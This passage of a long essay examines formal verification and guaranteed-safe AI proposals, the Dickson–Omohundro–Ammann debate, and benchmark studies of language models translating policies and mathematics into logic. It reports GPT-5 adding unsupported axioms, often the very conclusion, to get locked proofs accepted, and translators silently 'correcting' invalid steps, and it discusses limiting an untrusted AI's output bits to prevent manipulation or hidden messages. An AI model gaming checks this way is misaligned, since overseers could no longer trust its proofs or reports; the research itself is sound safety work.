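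Smith argues that every program works through a model, and every model leaves things out. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by their metal. A bicycle has too little metal to register, so the cyclist waits at a light that is working as designed. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith writes that "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later made the same point in a column, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The computing-history blogger egdaylight connects the column with Smith's paper.

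Smith also noticed how the wish for a proof affects what designers specify. They can prove that a system raises the voltage on a line, but people want it to launch a missile only if the attack is real. Designers who use containment verification deliberately settle for a property they can prove when they restrict file paths instead of trying to define a secret.

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer took the objection further, arguing that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do "is not even a theoretical possibility". *Program verification* distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures and therefore suitable for deductive proof, from programs, which Fetzer regards as causal models of those structures. A program runs on a physical machine, and no deduction can establish that the machine will behave as the mathematics requires.

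In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) offers a short counterexample to the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim, but the specification forbids nothing, like the empty rule about tool calls in the PocketFlow experiment.

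A better reply is that program verification applies mathematics to the world in the same way engineering does. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, rejects the charge that program verification is a "category error" and alludes to the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. An engineer cannot deduce that a particular steel beam obeys handbook equations, but it is not a mistake to use them to calculate its load. The calculation is as trustworthy as the evidence that the beam fits the equations. Fetzer was right that a proof about a running program also needs such evidence.

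### Why the gate does not need to understand its symbols

A related problem in philosophy is how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it, and not only to the people who interpret the system. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown characters. As a solution, he proposed connecting basic symbols to the world through a learned ability to recognise things from sensory input, then building other symbols from these. For example, a system that could recognise horses and stripes could form the symbol "zebra".

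The refund gate can work without solving this problem. `airlineCancelled` must be on record if and only if the airline cancelled the flight, but the word doesn't have to mean anything to the solver. Similarly, the zoo's computer doesn't understand what a coin is, but the turnstile works as long as the slot sends its signal only for valid coins and for every valid coin.

Solving Harnad's problem would not make the gate safe. A human clerk knows what "cancelled" means and can still misread a customer's complaint. The safety argument depends on a reliable match between symbols and facts, including in cases that a dishonest person has arranged. Harnad's account of how a system might connect symbols to things does not establish how often those connections would be correct.

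### World assumptions and the devices that supply facts

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson returned to the logic of the zoo turnstile in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). With W for the assumptions about the world, the designer's task is again to show that

W, S ⊢ R

Zave and Jackson distinguish statements about how the world is whether or not the machine works (W) from statements about how people want the world to be once the machine is running (R).

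For the company that receives Northgate Paper's invoice, R could be "we pay only what we owe", and S could be "the gate approves a payment only if it equals `amountOwed`". W then has to include the claims that `amountOwed` matches the real debt and that the bank transfers the approved amount. If the extractor records €4,800 for a debt of €480, W is false and the proof does not establish R, though R may still hold by luck, for instance if the bank rejects the transfer. A contradictory W is worse, because anything follows from a contradiction, so the designer could "prove" every requirement, including ones the system plainly violates.

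David Parnas and Jan Madey's four-variable model, published in *Functional Documents for Computer Systems* (1995), separates the parts of W that concern devices from the rest. The variables are the real quantities the system monitors (m), the inputs the software receives (i), the outputs it produces (o) and the real quantities it controls (c). Five relations connect them:

- NAT(m, c) contains the combinations that nature and the surroundings allow.
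- IN(m, i) contains the inputs that the sensors may report for each real situation.
- SOF(i, o) describes what the software does.
- OUT(o, c) describes what the motors, valves or payment systems do with each output.
- REQ(m, c) is the requirement.

The software is acceptable if, for all values of the four variables,

NAT(m, c) ∧ IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) → REQ(m, c)

For the four-legged robot, m includes the real floor, and i includes the bits that encode it. The proof about the robot's shield concerns SOF, and the simulated trials in effect used a perfect IN.

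Because IN is a relation, it can describe an imprecise sensor. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, IN pairs a real temperature of 46 degrees with every reading from 45.5 to 46.5, and the proof must hold for all of them.

It is much harder to write IN for a language model that reads customers' messages. A complaint about traffic may produce `airlineCancelled`, and so may almost any other message if the wording is unlucky or hostile. An IN that includes every possible error would pair almost every message with almost every set of facts. The designer could then prove that the gate pays no wrong refunds only if the gate never pays based on the extractor's output. The designer could instead assume that the extractor records a cancellation only when there was one. This makes the proof easy, but the assumption is a claim about the language model's accuracy, which only measurement can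 support.

### Dickson's three premises

In 2024 Andrew Dickson applied the older objection to both AI proposals and argued that formal verification would not, in the near term, produce strong guarantees against the main AI threats. Omohundro replied at length, as did Nora Ammann, who had helped coordinate the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, rejected the programme's central claims, though he likes formal tools as a supplement to current practice.

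Proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but nobody proved that it would land. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

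Ammann agrees that guarantees are about a model, but argues that certainty and estimates are not the only options, because a proof can also set an upper limit on a probability. Dickson answers that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is still unacceptable, and that the proposals themselves stress adversaries who search for any gap. Both points are fair. A proven limit of one in a billion would be valuable if the model behind it were sound, but an adversary would look for places where the model is wrong.

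Omohundro points out that engineers confidently build bridges, of which there are millions, using equations, material tables and design rules. A proof assistant could verify that a new design follows those rules. To show the value of such theory, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. Another participant in the debate objected that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that a designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries and called for formal models that include their attacks, though somebody would still have to think of those attacks.

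*The important threats are too complex to model.* Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Ammann replies that safety requires much less than predicting an illness. One could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the virus could get in. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it over-approximates the danger. This answers the demand for a simulated body well, but passing the test would not show that a sequence is harmless, since it might still encode a poison or a crop disease. The result also depends on the protein-binding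 model never missing a real interaction.

Omohundro avoids the biology. Experts would approve a list of safe sequences and cryptographically sign each one, and the synthesiser would provably refuse anything unsigned. This criterion is coarse, like the rules in containment verification, because the machine only has to check a signature. The claim that the listed sequences are safe becomes part of W, and a committee has to defend it.

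Omohundro also argues that the relevant physics is known. The standard model of particle physics and general relativity together predict experiments accurately at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, as long as gravity is not extreme, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Even if this is true, someone still has to derive the behaviour of a cell or a bridge from those laws. A critic noted that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and choose them using measurements. Omohundro accepts that some standard assumptions of statistical physics have no formal derivation, and would add them to the models as axioms. Omohundro acknowledges that an adversary able to control matter finely enough might violate these assumptions, but thinks this is unlikely.

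A stronger point in Omohundro's favour is that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. For example, they don't have to prove that an arbitrary program will stop if they give it a time limit and a safe fallback. This helps with the software and hardware that engineers build, but not with things they can't redesign, such as customers and the weather.

Even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of the world, which nobody can collect. Dickson cites a Google project that took years to map one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

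Ammann answers that exact predictions need complete data but limits often don't. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the distance from the resting position, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant. The first term cannot be negative, so |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). For a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position. Nobody needs to know where it started or how fast it was moving. Dickson's third premise is therefore false as a general claim, though it may be true of systems such as brains, for which nobody has a comparably simple law. The limit for the spring also depends on assumptions, including that nothing else pushes the weight.

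Dickson also argues that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the problems still to be solved, and propose comparing several sensors and having them sign their readings. A signature identifies the device that sent a reading, but a genuine thermometer will still sign the wrong temperature if somebody holds an ice pack against it.

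Hatfield-Dodds complains that the programme's advocates choose closed, well-understood settings when discussing whether it is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when explaining why it matters. Ammann accepts much of the narrower scope, recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds also wanted to see a working demonstration. The PocketFlow proof and the robot's shield have since provided limited ones, but neither includes a model of people's behaviour.

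### No guarantee, or only a conditional one

The strong conclusion in this debate, that no guarantee about the world is possible, is easily confused with the weak one, that every such guarantee depends on a model that the proof does not establish.

Dickson's argument supports the weak conclusion. A proof alone cannot establish that a tank stays cool or that a payment is right, but a proof combined with well-tested assumptions can justify great confidence. Researchers have verified parts of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions, assuming that the planes respond correctly to its advice. The result is useful because engineers can test that assumption. If a guarantee had to be free of empirical assumptions, nobody could guarantee anything about a physical object.

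Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar reply to critics who say the world is too complex to model. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to the strong conclusion, but it gives no reason to believe any particular model. They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI might have a model that no human can inspect, and it would need only one plan that works, whereas the defenders' model has to cover every such plan.

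A footnote in their paper shows what a conditional guarantee is worth over time. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system will satisfy its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The real probability may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

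The formula shows why short horizons are appealing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller runs only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead. Short horizons make each proof easier, but a hundred periods of ten steps still add up to 1,000. The risk from a wrong model falls only if somebody corrects the model between periods, or if the backup still works when the model is wrong. An adversary can also steer the system towards situations the model describes badly, so an ε measured in ordinary use may be far too low.

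Hatfield-Dodds argues that monitoring a running system for signs of a wrong model would be pointless if one had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on W, the obvious thing to do is check W while the system runs. Smith described the same remedy in 1985, with the example of a robot arm that reaches for a wheel and can use force sensors to find out whether its internal picture was right. Smith added that learning this way requires being able to recover from mistakes. That condition holds for a factory robot, which can try again, but not for a laboratory that has released a virus.

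### A tank that must stay below 50 degrees

Ammann illustrates sound over-approximation with a model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The claim can be true without being precise. Suppose a gate controls the heater in a water tank that starts at 20 degrees, and the designers assume the following:

- The thermometer is accurate to within half a degree.
- The heater warms the water by at most 2 degrees a minute.
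- The water does not get warmer while the heater is off.

Once a minute, the gate allows the heater to run for the next minute only if the thermometer reads 47 or less. At those readings, the water is at most 47.5 degrees, so a minute later it is at most 49.5. At a higher reading, the heater stays off and the water gets no warmer. The temperature therefore never exceeds 49.5 degrees. The proof does not require knowing the exact temperature, the weather or how much water people draw from the tank, as long as the three assumptions hold.

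Suppose the thermometer sticks at 46. The gate keeps the heater on and the tank overheats. A monitor that checks only the three assumptions will not detect the fault, because warming by "at most 2 degrees" includes not warming at all. To detect it, the designers must also assume something like a minimum heating rate of half a degree a minute. A working thermometer would then have to read at least 46.5 after three minutes, so the monitor can raise an alarm, but by that time the water may have reached 52.5 degrees.

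The designers can fix this by allowing the heater only at readings of 43 or less. If the thermometer sticks at 43, the water is at most 49.5 degrees when the alarm switches the heater off. The designers have now proved that the tank stays below 50 even if the thermometer sticks, but the water will be cooler. The monitor could miss a thermometer that still follows the water up and down but slowly drifts too low, so that fault would need its own assumption. Over-approximation works well here because people understand heaters and thermometers, and a tank that is sometimes too cool is still useful.

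### What a person might do after reading a message

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include people. They propose that the model list a set of things a person might do, rather than predict human behaviour exactly. The verifier would then have to approve the AI's action for everything on that list.

This can work for physical behaviour. A delivery robot can assume that a pedestrian may walk in any direction, up to some maximum speed, and keep its distance accordingly. Traffic is harder because if the model allows other drivers to do anything a car can do, an accident is possible on almost every road, and the verifier will reject almost any trip. Designers have to exclude some behaviour, such as drivers deliberately swerving into oncoming traffic, and the guarantee doesn't cover what they exclude.

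Persuasion is even harder to model. Suppose an AI writes messages to a company's staff, and the specification is that no message leads an employee to reveal a password. A sound model has to include every possible response to every message. Some employee might answer "Good morning" with a password, so the verifier would have to block even that. To let any message through, the designers must assume that certain messages will never lead anyone to reveal a password, and no theory of psychology supports that assumption for every reader. Statistics about large groups don't help much, because they can predict roughly how many of a million people will click on a link but not how one person will respond to a carefully chosen sentence.

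Hatfield-Dodds considers it absurd to claim that sound and useful over-approximations are feasible for the problems that matter. Another critic asked how anyone would build one for human psychology. This question matters because Ammann says the programme is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. Ammann also says the approach does not suit problems that depend on what individual people do. These statements are compatible only if the design keeps the AI from communicating freely with people.

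One way to do that is to limit how much the AI can express. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information and leaves almost no room for manipulation or hidden messages. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would accept a fixed limit on the number of bits. For example, a choice among 1,024 equally acceptable answers can convey 10 bits. The critic asked what share of economically valuable work would fit such a restriction. A calculation with a single provable result would fit, but a reply to the customer who was stuck in traffic would not, because it has no uniquely correct wording.

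## How often language models mistranslate ordinary text into logic

If a gate relies on an extractor, its guarantee depends on the extractor's accuracy. Researchers have measured how well language models translate textbook sentences, company policies and mathematical arguments into logic when nobody is trying to mislead them. The results range from almost perfect to almost always wrong, partly because the models and the difficulty of the text vary, and partly because of poor scoring methods and faulty answer keys.

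### Scoring a formula

Many of these tests use *first-order logic*, which adds ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is at least one x") to the predicates of the refund example. A model translates an English sentence into a formula, which the testers compare with a reference formula. The comparison is difficult because two correct formulas for the same sentence can look quite different.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) shows how common scoring methods go wrong. One example is "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference formula has separate predicates for being a country and for being in the EU, but a model might reasonably merge them into `CountryInEU`. The merged version scores only 0.18 out of 1 on BLEU, which is based on shared sequences of words. It scores 0.875 on LE (logical equivalence), which tries every combination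 of true and false for the predicates and measures how often the two formulas agree. But LE ignores ∀ and ∃, so it would give full marks to a formula about some country when the reference is about every country.

Another common method is to have the model translate a whole problem, use a solver to decide whether the conclusion follows, and compare the result with the known answer. A model gets the same score whether it mistranslated one sentence or all of them, and it can reach the right answer by luck. Brunello and colleagues instead give the model a fixed vocabulary and use a solver to test whether its formula is true in exactly the same situations as the reference formula.

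Scores based on resemblance can even rank errors in the wrong order. In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) changed the formula for "Holding companies hold several companies" to mean that every holding company holds every company. Three resemblance scores rated the result between 0.76 and 0.94. On a set of 267 deliberately damaged formulas, the same scores rated badly broken formulas higher than slightly damaged ones. Swapping ∀ for ∃ can ruin a formula's meaning by changing one character, while leaving out a minor detail can change more of the text.

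### Valid proofs from wrong premises

Testers can check without a reference formula that an output is well formed or that a proof based on it is valid, but these checks miss errors of meaning. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems and prove the answers in the proof checker Lean. One problem concerned "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 translated the relation between Max and the design as `Adores` and marked the conclusion true when it was false. A language model that reviewed the translations missed the change.

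Kim and colleagues tested whether models would distort a translation to get a proof accepted. When a single model did both the translation and the proof, 87% to 99% of its outputs passed Lean's checks, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Of the 124 wrong answers the researchers classified, 95 came from translations that the reviewing model considered faithful. A valid proof from faithful premises should not give a wrong answer unless the premises contradict each other or the answer key is wrong, and the researchers found eight such problems in one of their two datasets.

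In another test, the translation was locked before the model began the proof. GPT-5 then added unsupported axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A simple program can catch this by comparing the formulas before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the locked formulas, but it had already mistranslated some premises, and the rest of its work was consistent with those mistakes. A gate that uses a solver for the proof would avoid GPT-5's failure, because a solver cannot invent axioms, but it could still have DeepSeek-R1's, because the solver would accept the mistranslated premises as given.

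### Errors in the answer keys

Researchers commonly test translation into first-order logic on two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS. Experts wrote FOLIO, which consists of short stories with conclusions that may or may not follow. GPT-4 generated MALLS, which has a test set of 1,000 sentences that people checked. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) audited 275 FOLIO entries and the first 100 sentences of the MALLS test set. Two reviewers with training in logic each checked half of the entries, then checked each other's half and settled disagreements by discussion.

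They found wrong reference formulas in 117 of the FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 of the MALLS sentences (42%). Some were errors of form, such as a missing parenthesis, which a program could detect. Formulas that were well-formed but had the wrong meaning accounted for 32% of the FOLIO entries and 39% of the MALLS sentences.

One MALLS sentence reads, "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The reference formula was

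∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))

This means that every relaxing vacation has scenery and activities, which reverses the "if". The corrected formula is

∀x (Vacation(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x) → Relaxing(x)))

The same mistake in a gate could cause either kind of error. If "a refund is due if the airline cancelled" were translated as "if a refund is due, the airline cancelled", the solver could never derive that a refund is due, and the gate would refuse every customer. But if a gate blocks only payments that its rules forbid, reversing "a payment is forbidden if the supplier is not approved" would leave the solver unable to derive that any payment is forbidden, so the gate would allow every payment.

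A wrong reference formula penalises models that translate correctly. When Brunello and colleagues tested three models again with the corrected data, all of them improved:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

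The models also received corrected vocabularies in the second test, so the better answer key may not explain the whole gain. Still, earlier scores on these datasets probably understated how well models translate. Gemma 4's lead over GPT-4o-mini also grew, from 2.5 points on the original FOLIO data to almost 13 points on the corrected data.

Many of the remaining disagreements have no single right answer. The reviewers marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS sentences as ambiguous, for example because "either A or B" may or may not allow both. Gemma 4 translated 93.9% of the unambiguous MALLS sentences correctly. Company policies, like the Ryanair delay rule, are also ambiguous, so 93.9% may overstate its accuracy on them.

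The error rates in the audit are high partly because a FOLIO entry can be a whole story of about six sentences, which counts as wrong if any sentence is wrong. Per sentence, the audit's figures imply that about 82% of the reference formulas were right. The earlier benchmark by Brunello and colleagues scored single sentences and supplied the vocabulary. OpenAI's o3-mini translated 80% of FOLIO sentences correctly, and the three other models 72% to 74%. Some of those failures were errors in the answer key. FOLIO translates "Some musicians love music" as

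∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

This formula is true as long as anything exists that is not a musician. o3-mini wrote the correct formula, with ∧ in place of →, but was marked wrong. On 159 logic exercises whose answers instructors had validated, o3-mini scored 94% and the other models scored 84% or 85%.

A written policy is more like a story of several sentences than a single sentence, because one mistranslated rule can make many decisions wrong. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.94, and the errors are independent, it will translate a six-sentence text without error 69% of the time, but a fifty-sentence policy only about 5% of the time.

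### Airline fees, taxes, basketball and workplace conduct

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) of IBM tested complete decisions under written policies, translating the rules separately from the facts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into an *answer set program*, a type of logic program that can express defaults such as "allowed unless some rule forbids it". In the same step, Claude produced a form listing the facts that the program needed. For each query, an extractor filled in the form without seeing the policy, ordinary code turned the entries into predicates, and a solver derived the decision. The researchers acknowledge gaps in some of the rule translations.

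The researchers used four policies: an airline's baggage fees, US income tax, the rules on player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA), and a workplace conduct policy. Each policy had 300 queries, except the NBA rules, which had 216. Four openly available models served as extractors. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the whole policy and asked for the answer directly. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right one exactly, so a fee one dollar off was wrong.

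The table gives the share of correct decisions, with the better result from direct prompting in brackets.

| Extractor | Airline | Tax | NBA | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.00 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.96 (0.95) |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.94 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.07) | 0.50 (0.39) | 0.94 (0.96) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.49 (0.32) | 0.97 (0.96) |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.61 (0.01) | 0.31 (0.00) | 0.36 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.96) |

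The researchers also had a language model reword every query in six ways: lengthening it, paraphrasing it, adding distracting or misleading context, or giving it a cheerful or frustrated tone. Another model checked that the meaning was unchanged. With the formal rules, accuracy on reworded airline queries was 0.98, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.62 for the four extractors, close to the original figures. With direct prompting, no model answered a meaningful share of the reworded tax queries correctly.

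The logic program helped most where the rules involved long calculations from definite facts. It did not help with workplace conduct, where the rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs. The hard part there is deciding whether a message describes a violation, and the extractor must judge this before the solver starts. One message reminded staff that using vape pens before meetings is against the rules. With Granite as the extractor, the system classified the reminder as unsafe, apparently because it mentioned the forbidden behaviour.

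Granite's mistakes on the other policies were also ordinary. For a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland, it recorded the route as "U.S.", so the solver applied domestic baggage fees and charged $2,249 instead of $2,314. In an NBA case, it entered the salary from a player's new contract as his old salary, and the system missed a salary cap violation. Both errors are in effect false permits, since one undercharges the passenger and the other allows an illegal transaction.

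### Why every extractor scored 0.31 on tax

The tax queries came in three levels of difficulty, and all four extractors scored exactly 0.58 on the easiest, 0.28 on the middle and 0.07 on the hardest. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to make the same number of reading mistakes at every level. They all used the same rule translation, the same form and the same code connecting the two. The most likely explanation is that the extractors read most of the tax queries well enough, and that errors or gaps in these shared parts determined which answers were wrong.

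This is an inference. Nair and colleagues do not report it as a finding, and different queries could have failed each time even though the totals were equal. The cause could be a missing field in the form rather than a wrong rule. There were also reading errors. Granite copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the resulting tax was wrong by $1,956. A $200 error would normally change a tax bill by less than $200, so either the case was near a threshold or something else in the calculation was also wrong. Running the solver on correct, hand-entered facts would settle the question.

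GPT-OSS answered all 300 airline queries correctly, so the shared rules must have been adequate for all of them. The other extractors used the same rules, so their errors must come from translating the facts. Llama got 3% of the queries wrong, Qwen 6% and Granite 39%. A better extractor would fix the airline system for Granite's users, but if the inference about tax is right, it would barely help the tax system.

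### The same mathematics in different words

People can express the same fact in many ways, and a faithful translator should give equivalent formulas for all of them. Several studies have tested this on mathematics, where statements are precise and proof checkers are available. Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization.

In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate mathematical statements into Lean from their original wording and from paraphrases by both models. On a set of undergraduate problems, 37.5% of Claude's first attempts compiled with the original wording and 47.2% with Claude's own paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 9.7% to 7.0% with Claude's paraphrases. Wording affected the output, but the study doesn't show that it changed the meaning of the translations,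 because Moore and Shah measured only compilation and BLEU. The models also wrote the paraphrases from the formal statements, which may have made some of them easier to translate back.

*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) tested seven models on mathematical problems paraphrased by fixed rules. Most of the models' sensitivity to paraphrasing came from failures to produce valid Lean code. These failures are less dangerous for a gate, because a program can detect invalid code and stop.

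Translating a whole proof is harder than translating a statement. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, used 744 problems with informal proofs, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. An output counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and a language model judged that both the statement and the proof matched the input. On competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs were fully correct 17.2% to 22.5% of the time, depending on the wording. ProofBridge, a model trained for this task, did better than Gemini on the original wording but worse on all four paraphrases.

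Gui and colleagues then made 2,637 small edits, many of which introduced errors, to see whether the translations would reproduce them. In one proof, they changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge still translated it as 2². When the edit changed a number or symbol in a proof, five of the seven models reproduced the change in only 6.3% of the outputs that could be classified. In nearly all the others, they restored the original. The two systems designed for translating proofs reproduced the change more often, ProofBridge in 41.8% of outputs and ProofFlow in 26.1%.

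Some of this behaviour comes from the set-up. Four of the models were trained to prove theorems, not to translate, and the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages models to fix errors. Fixing errors helps a mathematician who wants a proof, but not someone who wants to know whether the original proof was right.

### A false statement that becomes true in translation

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour *silent correction* and build a large test for it. They collected 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that experts had marked as free of errors. A language model then changed each step slightly to make it invalid. Three other models judged that 97.8% of the changes had worked, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed.

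Eight systems translated the valid and invalid versions of each step into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover proved the translation of an invalid step, the system had silently corrected the step. If it refuted the translation of a valid step, the system had introduced an error. This method needs no reference formulas, but it gives only a lower limit on how often translations are unfaithful, because it misses true steps that become different true statements and any mistakes the prover fails to expose.

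One correction involved the equation 3ˣ = 5, which has a real solution but no whole-number solution. The researchers changed a 45 elsewhere in the step to 51, and the conclusion no longer followed. A translator called Kimina had used real numbers for the original step, but it declared x to be a whole number in the altered one. This made the premises impossible to satisfy, so any conclusion followed from them, including the false one.

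All four specialised translators often corrected invalid steps. Goedel was the best of the four on valid steps, and on the three harder sets of problems it was also the most likely to repair invalid ones. The four general-purpose models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, silently corrected steps less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised models do so more often because their training rewards statements that can be proved.

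Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most faithful systems in this test, yet it undid nearly all the edits to proofs in the study by Gui and colleagues. The difference may arise because Gui and colleagues usually left the theorem and the rest of the proof intact, so the model could work out what the edited line should have been. The single steps and premises in this test offer fewer clues.

Silent correction could lead a gate that checks an agent's reasons to approve a faulty argument. Suppose the rules grant refunds only for cancellations, and an agent writes, "The flight operated late, so the customer is owed a refund." Given a faithful translation, the solver would reject the argument. A translator that tends to repair faulty arguments might record a cancellation instead, and the solver would then approve the refund. These studies tested only mathematics, so how often this happens with business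 rules is unknown.

### From the solver's answer back to English

Many systems have a language model explain the solver's result to the user, which adds another translation at the end. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five openly available models a formula and a verified verdict on whether any assignment of true and false could satisfy it. The models had to report the verdict and state the conclusion. Without interference, four were right every time, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases (1.7%). The models did much worse when an attacker planted text next to the verdict.

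The formulas had only eight or ten variables and the answer was always yes or no, so this was an easy test. Explaining why a policy allows part of a refund leaves more room for error. Huang and Deng recommend using ordinary code to print simple answers directly. In the refund system, a bad explanation wouldn't affect the payment, because the gate acts on the solver's result. But a customer might be told a refund is coming when the gate has blocked it, and a doctor or engineer may act on a reversed answer.

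### From test scores to a working gate

The bound on wrongful approvals depends on P(F), the chance of a false permit, which none of these studies measures. They report overall accuracy, which counts false permits together with false refusals and errors that don't affect the decision. Two extractors with the same accuracy could therefore have very different rates of false permits.

Test questions are also more complete than real messages. The baggage queries state where the passenger is flying and what each bag weighs, whereas the customer who wrote "my flight was a mess" left out the fact the rule depends on. The sentence benchmarks of Brunello and colleagues supply a suitable vocabulary, but someone has to create one for a new policy. Other differences make the scores too pessimistic. Several tested models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and products such as Amazon's add checks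 that catch some mistranslations.

A perfect score on a short test leaves a lot of uncertainty. An extractor with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent queries without a mistake, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. GPT-OSS's perfect result on airline fees therefore can't rule out an error rate close to 1%, the rate assumed for the imaginary airline's refund messages. The error rate on the reworded queries was about 2%. To show with the same confidence that errors occur less than once in 10,000 messages, the airline would need about 30,000 test messages without a mistake, and they would have to resemble the messages its customers send.

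## Tests of written policies compiled into rules for AI agents

Benchmarks of translation accuracy score answers as right or wrong. When translated rules control an agent, a mistake can allow a forbidden change to someone's booking or stop the agent from doing its job. Several groups have turned written policies into gates that allow or block an agent's actions, and have tested them with simulated customers.

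The usual test is τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, using tools that look up and change records. The benchmark supplies a written policy for each business, and an agent without a gate receives the policy with its instructions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this setup with Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. On the airline tasks, 66.3% of the tool calls that changed a record violated the policy, most often because the agent had not obtained the customer's confirmation.

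A policy compiler moves enforcement out of the model. It processes the document once and produces rules that attach conditions to tools. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", for example, the NOMOS compiler produced

block `update_reservation_flights` while `cabin_is_basic_economy`

When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error that includes the policy sentence, so that the agent can try something else.

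### Rules by hand, in Datalog and in verified Python

An engineer can write such rules directly, as in *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), where rules decide whether an agent may use a third-party tool at all. One example rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. The rules correctly classified up to 88% of 16 test tools. With added facts from the tools' source code, they caught more dangerous behaviour but also blocked more harmless tools.

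Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a gate whose rules are in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. One rule is

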